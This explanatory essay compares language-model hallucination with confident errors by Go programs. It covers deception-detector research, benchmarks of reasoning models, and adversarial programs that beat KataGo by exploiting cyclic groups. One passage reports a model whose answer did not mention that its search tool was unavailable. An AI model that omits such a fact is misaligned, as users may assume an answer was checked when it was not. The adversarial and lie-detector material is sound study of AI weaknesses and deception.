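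He also makes the stronger claim that when researchers look inside a hallucinating model, they find features related to deception, so the model fails a kind of lie-detector test. He made the same claim in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*, and based it there on *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large team. That paper is probably his source here too, but it supports much less than he says.

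In *Representation Engineering*, researchers told a model to be honest in some cases and dishonest in others, and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished honest from dishonest cases in new examples with over 90% accuracy. They then used the pattern as a lie detector. The paper reports that the detector can pick up hallucinations as well as deliberate falsehoods, but it gives no detection rate with that claim and leaves a full evaluation to future work. Alexander's earlier post turned this into a claim that the honesty signal drops whenever a model hallucinates.

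The detector also reacted to things other than lies. In one test, it gave a slight signal when a model playing a student truthfully reported a grade of D−. The model had assigned a probability of 39.8% to D and 37.3% to C. The researchers took this as a sign of potential dishonesty, but it could equally indicate uncertainty. One of Alexander's readers raised the same doubt about the deception features in general.

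Other research gives reasons to distinguish lying from guessing. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that when a readout of a model's internal state was more accurate than the model's answers, in many cases this was because the readout was better calibrated on uncertain questions. Some researchers had taken such differences as evidence of lying. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, asked a small Llama model to lie about facts that it normally got right. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, reduced its rate of false answers to its ordinary error rate, so the remaining errors evidently did not depend on those heads. This is only weak evidence about hallucination in general, because the researchers chose questions on which the model rarely hallucinated.

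A more basic problem is that testing a lie detector requires examples known to be lies or honest mistakes. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have them. *Do I Know This Entity?* found internal features that seem to distinguish people and things a model can recall facts about from those it can't, but detecting that a model lacks knowledge doesn't show that it is being deceptive. Alexander dropped "lies" from his title because a model that guesses badly may have no better answer to give.

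### What carries over to Go

The argument that language models guess because graders score "I don't know" the same as a mistake has no counterpart in Go. A Go program cannot abstain, and games end in a win or a loss, so AlphaGo's training had no "I don't know" answers to score.

The training also did not reward exaggerated confidence. Suppose a player wins 70% of the games from a certain kind of position. On the value network's scale, where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win, a 70% chance is 0.4. Returning 0.4 minimizes the network's average squared error, at 0.84. If it returns 0.8 instead, which means 90%, the error rises to 1.00. A right-or-wrong exam does not penalize overconfidence in this way, because a lucky guess earns the same point whether the model sounds sure or hesitant. Despite this training, AlphaGo put its chance of winning at about 70% after the losing move 79. A system can therefore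 produce a confident wrong output without being rewarded for bluffing.

Defenders of a common cause can reply that the pretraining argument applies to any system that learns to generate examples like those it has seen, including AlphaGo's original policy network. Kalai and colleagues write that the argument doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on a particular kind of network. AlphaGo's value network learned from positions labeled as wins and losses, so it is close to being a classifier, and the usual causes of misclassification apply to it even without this argument.

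This supports a common cause only in a broad sense. Poor models, hard computation, unfamiliar inputs and faulty data cause errors in almost every system that learns, including image classifiers. The theory doesn't imply that AlphaGo's error in game 4 and a language model's invented birthday have the same cause, and the main cause of the invented birthday is absent in Go.

Language models are easier to compare with game-playing systems when they also have to choose between options. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave models this kind of choice in 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave two names and a description that fitted both people, except for one fact that ruled out one of them. The researchers also asked about that fact separately for each scientist. They tested models from four companies, each at two levels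 of reasoning, and error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

The model had answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the errors, depending on the model and setting. It got both wrong in at most 5.5% of the errors. Missing knowledge can hardly explain most of these failures, though some of the correct answers may have been lucky. When the researchers put both scientists' full profiles in the prompt, six of the eight setups made no errors.

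Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations that override the decisive detail. Their simplest example is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking even though the car has to be there, presumably because short distances usually go with walking. The researchers could not inspect the training data to confirm this explanation. A simple preference for famous names did not account for the results, because the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

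The study shows a kind of error that the grading argument can't explain, though it doesn't test the argument directly because it leaves out abstention. A reward for guessing can explain why a model answers when it could decline, but not why a model that has to pick one of two names picks the wrong one after getting the relevant facts right. Kalai and colleagues could put such errors in their "poor models" category, but that category is broad enough to include almost any error that the others don't cover.

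## The view that both fail when a first answer goes unchecked

A language model that gets each fact about two scientists right but then picks the wrong scientist might catch its mistake if it checked its answer. Demis Hassabis thinks models need to do this much more. In the December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind: The Podcast, host Hannah Fry asked him whether Gemini, the company's language model, could report its confidence as the protein-structure program AlphaFold does. Hassabis said that it should, but that for now it sometimes answers when it probably shouldn't. He compared today's models to a person on a bad day who tells you "the first thing that comes to their mind". He said that this is fine most of the time, but that with a difficult question you would want to pause and review your answer before giving it. He wants models to use their thinking steps for this.

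Many models already reason before they answer. Hassabis said that this improves their answers, but that they don't consistently use the time to double-check them. He put progress on this at perhaps 50%. He also said that developers still have to work out how to train a model to give its uncertainty as an answer. If a check shows that a birthday is only a guess, the model must still answer that it is uncertain, and on this point Hassabis's view overlaps with the grading argument of Kalai and colleagues.

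Hassabis cites AlphaGo as a model for the remedy. He says developers are building something like it, because a language model starts from human knowledge, but the search or thinking on top of the model is at an early stage. In his view, they can't yet use language models as reliably as his team used AlphaGo, though AlphaGo's task was much easier because it was a game. It goes beyond what he said to claim that game-playing programs and language models both fail when a first answer isn't adequately checked.

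### How far the comparison with tree search goes

AlphaGo could play without search by running its policy network once and choosing the most probable move, which would correspond to a language model starting its answer immediately. With search, AlphaGo can reject its first choice, as it did when it played move 37 against Lee Sedol. A reasoning model also does more work before it answers. The number of tokens it writes while reasoning roughly corresponds to the number of search visits per move in Go, and more search makes Go programs stronger.

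In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Hassabis said that the better a model is, the less search it needs. Traditional chess programs may look at millions of possible moves for each decision, AlphaGo and AlphaZero at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at only a few hundred moves. He expected that language models would need a similar planning search on top of the model itself.

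The comparison breaks down because AlphaGo's search can rely on the rules of Go, which are built into its software. When a simulation places a stone, the software removes any captured stones and produces exactly the position that would arise on a real board. The value network may misjudge that position, but the position itself is correct. A language model writes each step of its reasoning with the same network that would have produced the unchecked first answer, so the step itself can be false. Unless the model uses a tool or reads a source, nothing outside the network can correct the mistake.

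Reasoning should therefore help most when the answer follows from information in the question, as with the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, or from facts the network can recall reliably. It should not help with a birthday the network never learned.

### Reasoning models compared with one another

The best-known evidence against the idea that more reasoning reduces hallucinations comes from the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI (2025) published with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. OpenAI compared them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people.

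| Model | PersonQA, accuracy | PersonQA, hallucination rate | SimpleQA, accuracy | SimpleQA, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but also gave more correct answers. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong, and called for more research into the cause. The company had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world.

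The figures look like shares of all questions, since o3's two SimpleQA rates add up to 100%. If so, o1 left about 37% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only about 8%. For every hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1. Much of the difference may therefore come from o3 answering more often. Because o1 also reasons before it answers, the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without reasoning.

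Error rates also rose and fell among later models. According to Aigazine's summary of an OpenAI system card, an AI grader with web access looked for major errors in responses to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. It found at least one in 7.3% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking, 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking. All three are reasoning models, so the presence of reasoning alone can't explain the changes.

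The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a benchmark, AA-Omniscience, whose main score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is not on the same scale as OpenAI's rates. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% has given 20 wrong answers.

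Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Both models ran at their maximum reasoning setting, and Astra used fewer tokens per task across Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests, so longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another comparison of the two models, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, and the gap was particularly large at very low reasoning settings. This could mean that Astra's first answers are better, or that Sol already corrected many of its errors when it had time to reason. The second explanation would support Hassabis.

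A low hallucination rate doesn't require reasoning. In one set of AA-Omniscience standings from September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model without reasoning. A model can reach such a figure, however little it knows, by almost always abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. In the same standings, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at the "high" reasoning setting and 43 at the next level up. Comparing two settings of one model is a better test of extra reasoning than comparing two releases, though the model already reasons a lot at both of these settings.

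### The same model with reasoning on and off

Researchers can separate the effect of reasoning from that of training by asking a model the same questions with reasoning on and off. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that compares answers with a known reference world, did this with two Claude models. The models could answer some questions by reading the supplied information carefully, but others required them to simulate what would happen next.

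| Model and question type | Errors without reasoning | Errors with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, reading | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Opus 4.6, reading | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, simulation | 19.7% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, simulation | 20.1% | 25.2% |

Reasoning more than halved the reading errors but increased the simulation errors by about a quarter or a fifth. *HalluWorld* suggests that extra reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. This hypothesis fits the difference from Go, where the software computes every intermediate position from the rules. The improvement on reading questions supports Hassabis's view, because the model had the information it needed to check its answers.

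*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) examines how switching on reasoning changes each answer to questions that depend on memory. Let r₀₁ be the share of questions on which reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one, and r₁₀ the share on which it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The change in accuracy is r₀₁ − r₁₀. If reasoning corrects 8 answers in 100 and spoils 7, accuracy rises by only 1 point, although 15 answers have changed.

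The paper uses the term "thinking-induced hallucination" for answers that were right at first but became wrong with longer thinking. It argues that when the relevant knowledge is uncertain, longer thinking creates no new evidence and may instead lead the model to confuse people or things, or to elaborate on unsupported associations.

Reasoning can still help a model recall facts it has learned but would not produce immediately. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites work in which the extra tokens seem to help the model reach such facts. On the benchmark, reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, but more reasoning did not make this worse. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. That result is hard to interpret because the model often exceeded the token limit while reasoning at medium and high settings.

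If reasoning models hallucinate more even though more reasoning does not raise the rate, their training may be responsible. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports conflicting findings about this. One study found that models hallucinated less after training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can verify, but that either stage alone tended to increase hallucination. Another found that the reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after training on examples. The second finding would fit the grading argument if the rewards favored a lucky guess over declining to answer.

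### How a check can confirm a mistake

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and a check catches 80% of wrong answers, whatever caused them. One check leaves 40 errors, and a second, independent check leaves 8. Now suppose 150 of the 200 errors come from a false association that also makes the check fail. The first check catches 40 of the other 50 errors, leaving 160 in total. The second leaves 152, and more checks of this kind can't bring the total below 150.

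Kalai and colleagues tested a remedy that uses no outside information: a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Their accuracy figures and scores for GPT-5 on SimpleQA imply that this reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, which strongly supports combining checking with abstention. The method works well on a question like the birthday one, where DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. It misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer twice, and a third attempt might well repeat that answer.

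Reviewing an answer within the same reasoning seems to be a weaker check. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues cites research in which such reflection mostly confirmed the first answer. The same research found that including reflection in the training text made the model's first answers more accurate. Reflection may therefore help mainly by teaching the model to give better first answers, rather than by catching bad ones. Other researchers cited in the survey think reflection prevents reasoning from collapsing, so the question isn't settled.

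Models do better when asked to find errors in a finished text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested the Qwen3 family with and without reasoning. On one test set, reasoning helped the models locate false passages more accurately and correct them. In the paper's examples, they checked dates, places and people's affiliations one by one before reaching a verdict. On another set, reasoning helped the models find more of the hallucinations but also made them less likely to say they were uncertain, so a model can get better at checking and still be more confident than its knowledge justifies.

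Within one answer, an early mistake can also cause later ones, because each new token depends on what the model has already written. If the model wrongly writes that a scientist was born in 1950, it is likely to add a graduation date and a retirement age that fit 1950, because later sentences in ordinary text usually agree with earlier ones. These details make the false date look better supported, though they all depend on it. The same can happen in reasoning, where the model may produce arguments for an early error instead of correcting it. Hu, Gu and colleagues list "flaw repetition", in which a model keeps returning to the same faulty reasoning, as a known failure of reasoning models.

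Long chains of reasoning make this worse. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and any error ruins the result, the chain is right only about 67% of the time. If the model corrects half of its errors as it goes, the figure rises to about 82%. A useful check therefore has to interrupt the chain, and the text already written makes that harder.

AlphaGo's search is less exposed to this problem. Each simulation starts again from the current position, so the program can abandon a bad line and try another. It also receives the actual board before every turn, even if it had predicted a different position. A language model has to continue from what it has already written unless it writes a correction or starts over.

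But AlphaGo did check its first answer in game 4, since it searched before playing the losing move 79. More search could have helped if the cause was a horizon effect. If the cause was a weakness in the value network, the search itself relied on faulty estimates. Averaging thousands of those estimates removes much of the random error but not an error they all share.

Both explanations fit the claim that AlphaGo lacked an adequate check, but almost any error by any system does too, since an adequate check is one that would have caught the error. The claim is informative only if it specifies which check would have caught which error. To catch an error about an arbitrary fact that the network never learned, a check would need information from outside the network.

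### Looking the answer up

Retrieval, in which a model searches the web or a collection of documents, is the closest thing a chatbot has to the rules of Go. In the test with pairs of similar scientists, giving the model their full profiles removed the errors in most setups. That is a favorable case, because Hu and colleagues supplied the right documents, so the model didn't have to find them.

Language models can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains the information they need. Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions like the one about whether to walk or drive to a car wash, each with a tempting answer that the situation rules out. DeepSeek's model chose wrongly on 36.4% of them, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. A person could work out the right answer from the question, so these errors best match Hassabis's description of an unchecked first thought.

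A model that looks something up must also judge whether the source is reliable, or it may replace a gap in its knowledge with someone else's error. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested this by giving models sources with valid statistics and sources with impossible ones. The models responded to whether a source sounded methodical but hardly at all to whether its numbers could be true. Every model's scores for the two kinds of source were within 0.03 of each other, with reasoning on or off. The weakness was present before the reasoning began, and the reasoning didn't correct it.

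Language models sometimes answer without doing the lookup a task calls for. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a task that would normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable and counted how often the final message failed to mention this. It found that, at maximum reasoning effort, Sol's failure rate was more than ten times Astra's. A user who reads an answer that doesn't mention the missing search may assume that the model checked it against a source.

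## Whether gaps in experience explain the errors of Go programs

The rules of Go give a program a reliable check that chatbots lack, and by 2022 the strongest Go programs had trained by self-play for years. If self-play removes errors like AlphaGo's delusions, a poor player should never beat such a program. Researchers tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which David Wu released in 2019. KataGo learns from self-play much as AlphaZero did, and a single network serves as both the policy network and the value network.

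### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo so it could not learn from its losses, and had the attacker play against it repeatedly. The attacker started with random weights. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or gave KataGo more visits per move.

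The attacker also ran a tree search that used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. During a game, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, though it was trained with only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules for computer Go. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its last move, but it won only 1.2% of them. The attacker's network, which had learned from such games, predicted the results almost exactly, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions.

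The team then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost every game. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a more serious weakness involving cyclic groups.

In Go, connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to them are the group's liberties. A player who fills the last liberty captures the group. A cyclic group forms a closed loop, usually with some of the opponent's stones inside. The attacker places a few stones that look dead, lets KataGo enclose them in a loop, then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it.

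In one game the researchers analyzed, the attacker opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker laid the stones for the inside of the loop at move 20 and began to surround KataGo at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved its group and won by a huge margin. The researchers think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move.

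Extra search made KataGo harder to beat, but not by much:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The attacker used 600 visits, and its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

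The attacker is nevertheless a bad Go player. A novice on the research team beat it as both Black and White, and on a public Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It therefore wins by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing better Go.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game it lost, often until one move before the capture. Much of this confidence was justified, because with perfect play KataGo could still have won until it missed its last chance to save the group. In 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came an average of about eight moves after that missed chance. KataGo's high estimates were therefore wrong for about as long as AlphaGo's were in game 4 against Lee Sedol.

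At least two other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs, and the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

People can also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo, the strongest program available on the server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Because a person can use the exploit against both programs, it can't depend on one exact sequence of moves or on a quirk of one network.

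### How far search repairs the error

More search could raise KataGo's win rate by improving its judgment of cyclic groups or by making it less likely to build them. To test whether its judgment improves, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits. Each position was its last chance to win. More search corrected some of these errors. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

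But the attacker can make the trap deeper. When KataGo used 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of about six moves after KataGo's last chance. When KataGo used ten million visits and the attacker had trained against more search, the average was about eight. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

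A likely reason is that KataGo's search relies on the network it is meant to correct. If the network rates a cyclic group as safe, the search gives few visits to attacks on the group because they look pointless. When the search does follow such an attack, the network scores each new position as good for KataGo until the capture is very close. The software applies the rules correctly throughout, but this exposes the network's mistake only once the search reaches the capture.

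This is a problem for the view that confident errors come from a lack of checking, because KataGo checked its move far more thoroughly than any language model checks an answer.

### Wu's explanation

David Wu's explanation begins with the design of KataGo's network, which is convolutional. Each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbors, so information moves one point per layer and takes many layers to cross a large group.

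To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs something like a count of the group's liberties. Wu suggests that the network learned a simple way to get one during training. Suppose the layers so far have counted three liberties to the east of a stone, and the stone has one liberty of its own. The next layer then passes a count of four to the stone's western neighbor. Counts travel in the other directions in the same way. If the group is a line or branches like a tree, every count reaches a tip and stops, so no total includes the same liberty twice.

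Because a loop of stones has no end, the count of liberties travels around it and returns to its starting point. The count doesn't record which liberties it already includes, so the network adds them again. After two circuits, a loop with five liberties would appear to have ten. The network therefore rates the group as much safer than it is.

A correct method would have to keep track of where each liberty had been counted, which is harder to learn and takes up more of the network. Wu estimates that large loops with a real fight around them occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. The simple method works in all the others, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it. Small loops, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because a few layers can span them and they appear all the time. Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea.

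This claim is more specific than saying that KataGo had seen too few loops. A language model whose training data included a person's birthday at most once lacks a fact it could not have worked out, whereas KataGo had learned a method for judging groups that gave wrong answers for a rare class of them.

Wu supported the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the loop but kept the stones inside it surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged them. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by changing the color of one stone in a position from a real game. This left the best move and the safety of every group unchanged and altered the score by at most one point, but the evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically.

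These tests are good evidence that the loop itself causes the error. They are weaker evidence that the network miscounts, because breaking the loop would also help if the network had some other difficulty with loops. KataGo's network also receives some liberty counts from a hand-written routine, which is a reason to doubt that it literally miscounts.

### Three defenses

If Go programs make these errors because they have seen too few examples of certain positions, training on more examples should fix them. From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with cyclic groups, and he later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a KataGo network that used search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

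Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): Wu's added positions, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different type of network. New attackers beat all three. The table's last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with the computing power used to train the defended program.

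| Defended program | Error exploited | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

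Wu's added positions worked well against attacks that KataGo had already faced. One attacker had won 65% of its games, but after Wu included positions from it, it won only 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which makes KataGo build larger loops, and it won 56% of its games even at 65,536 visits.

For the second defense, the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, and lost only a few percent of those games when it used enough search. A tenth version of the attacker, which KataGo had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 visits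 but only 4% at 4,096, so the rounds made KataGo harder to exploit when it searched more.

If a gap in experience explains these results, the gap must be in particular variations of the cyclic attack rather than in cyclic groups generally. Cyclic groups were not rare in the nine-round training, since the attackers kept producing them in nearly a fifth of the games, yet KataGo had to learn each variation separately. To a person, the successive versions of the attacker differ only in minor ways, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all. A person can beat the tenth, for example, by capturing the stones inside the loop before losing the loop itself. The separately trained attacker requires a different but also simple defense, which is to avoid filling the last liberty of one's own group.

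A defender of the first view can reply, as Wu has, that each variation was still rare. Loops differ in size, number of liberties, the shape of the stones inside and much else, so a few attackers will only ever show a small fraction of the combinations. But ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, and KataGo plays them superbly without having seen every case. What it learned from those fights did not carry over to loops, so the size of the gap depends on how well the network generalizes as well as on how many examples it sees.

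### What the transformer result rules out

The third defense tested Wu's explanation directly. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which a layer can combine information from anywhere on the board, so liberty counts no longer have to pass from neighbor to neighbor. They trained this program from scratch on its own games until it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

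The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Training this attacker took a lot of computing power relative to the program it beat (467% in the table), but most of that went into training the earlier attacker. The further training took less computing power than training the transformer did.

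The transformer also failed a version of the edited-position test. The team built a position on a small 11 by 11 board that Black should win, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the team swapped one stone to break the loop, that figure fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly too.

So convolution isn't necessary for the error, and the part of Wu's explanation that depends on it can't be the whole cause. The rest of the explanation could still be right, because loops are rare in self-play and a transformer could learn its own shortcut that works for almost every other group. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

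In the conference version of the paper, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays an equal opponent that judges positions the same way may have little reason to explore. In arguing for self-play, David Silver said that a program that overrates a position will steer towards it, lose and learn from the loss. But it loses only if its opponent can exploit the mistake. In self-play, the side that could capture the loop uses the same network, so it also rates the loop as safe and may never attack it. The side with the loop then wins, which appears to confirm the wrong estimate.

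The transformer's vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of decreasing with further self-play. Tseng and colleagues found that both the transformer and a small convolutional network became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. We would expect the opposite if self-play gradually removed all such errors.

### The gift error

The attack that won 91% of games against the December 2023 network got KataGo to give away two stones, without using loops. KataGo adds a second stone to one that the attacker can capture, and the attacker takes both. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that should have been dead.

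*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a typical game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was harmless. A similar offer at move 344 revived an entire group of its opponent's stones, and another at move 366 decided the game.

The mistake is odd because the network's input marks moves that this rule forbids, and KataGo had trained with the rule. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained nothing. Wu notes that similar shapes are fairly common in real games but are usually harmless because the moves come in a different order. When he switched the rule on and off in the attacker's positions, the network's predictions did not change. His best guess is that the network learned from the many harmless cases and did not learn the rare exception. If he is right, the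 network was familiar with the shape, and only the combination of shape, move order and rule was new to it.

More search fixes the gift error much more easily than the cyclic one. The gift attack's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. Pelrine made the gift attack work against KataGo when it used no search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. He beat the same network at 4,096 visits with a large cyclic group, on his third attempt.

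The difference is how soon the damage appears. A gift goes wrong within two or three moves, so a brief search of the area finds the consequence. A loop can be doomed many moves before its capture, and an attacker can lengthen the delay. The network is wrong in both errors, but in the cyclic error the consequence may also lie beyond the search. Aja Huang's two possible explanations for game 4, a horizon effect and a poor value network, could therefore both be right.

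### A rule that self-play doesn't learn

Cyclic groups and gifts both involve something unusual. In the game of Nim, self-play fails on a rule that applies to every position.

Nim starts with several heaps of objects. Players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. A player finds the right move by splitting each heap into powers of two and leaving an even number of each power. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 become 2 + 1, 4 and 4 + 1, which makes two fours, one two and two ones. The player should take two objects from the heap of 3, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with two fours and two ones. Any reply makes at least one of these counts odd, and the player can always make them all even again.

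This is a parity rule, which means it depends only on whether each number is odd or even. A child can follow it with pencil and paper, but Bei Zhou and Søren Riis reported in the journal Machine Learning in 2026 that AlphaZero-style self-play learns it only on small boards.

The failure probably occurs because similar positions have opposite values. Removing a single object from a lost position always produces a won one, so resemblance to earlier positions doesn't help a network judge a new one. A lack of relevant positions can't be the cause, because every position obeys the same rule. Playing more games wouldn't remove this limit on what the training method learns.

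In most of Go, resemblance to earlier positions is usually a good guide, which is why the networks play so well. But parts of the game require exact reasoning. Wang and colleagues built a board on which Black can always win by following a simple plan: connect any two of Black's groups that White threatens to separate, and if there is no such threat, connect any two others. KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of these games as Black. The researchers suspect that the difficulty is following the plan over many moves without a single mistake. Ladders may be hard for a similar reason.

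Gaps in experience explain only some of the errors of game-playing programs. The cyclic error probably requires both a rare kind of position and a method that generalizes badly to it, while the Nim error requires only a method that generalizes badly.

### Ordinary games and trained opponents

The attacker's 97% win rate measures how often KataGo loses to an opponent trained specifically to produce one kind of mistake, not how often it misjudges games in general. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the cyclic weakness before their work. According to Wu, a notable case comes up in professional play only once every few years.

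Other errors showed up in ordinary play. Go programs misread ladders, sometimes missed that the opponent could capture a very large group on the next move, and made mistakes in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening. KataGo's developers gave the network a hand-written ladder reader and liberty counts instead of waiting for self-play to solve these problems. They also started some self-play games from the difficult opening positions.

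Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer without KataGo's collection of special positions because they did not have it. The professional Ryan Li then played the Flying Dagger against the program in a fast game, gained a large early lead when it made mistakes, and won. In the next game he agreed to avoid that opening and lost. Li needed only an opening that strong players already knew, and he had no attacker to learn from.

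Antonoglou's statement that AlphaGo's successors no longer hallucinated is therefore too strong, even if it covers only errors that appear without a trained opponent. Wang and colleagues also cite work on AlphaZero itself by Finbarr Timbers and others, who trained an opponent against a replica of it. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

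It is still plausible that self-play, larger networks and targeted fixes at least made serious errors much rarer in ordinary games. Silver expected AlphaGo to suffer a delusion in about one game in five against a human who had not trained to cause one. KataGo's best-known weakness requires a kind of position that arises naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. These figures suggest a large drop, though they don't measure quite the same thing.

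Language models can hallucinate when nobody is trying to trick them, as when a person asks a chatbot for an obscure birthday and gets an invented one. AlphaGo's delusions and the transformer's loss in the Flying Dagger resemble such cases more closely than the cyclic attack does.

KataGo remains a standard tool in 2026. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026) measures how tense a position is using KataGo's estimates of who will own each point on the board. The overall results stayed stable when the researchers varied the search between 20 and 200 visits. This is reassuring for ordinary positions, but it would not expose an error that the network makes at both settings, as it does with cyclic groups.

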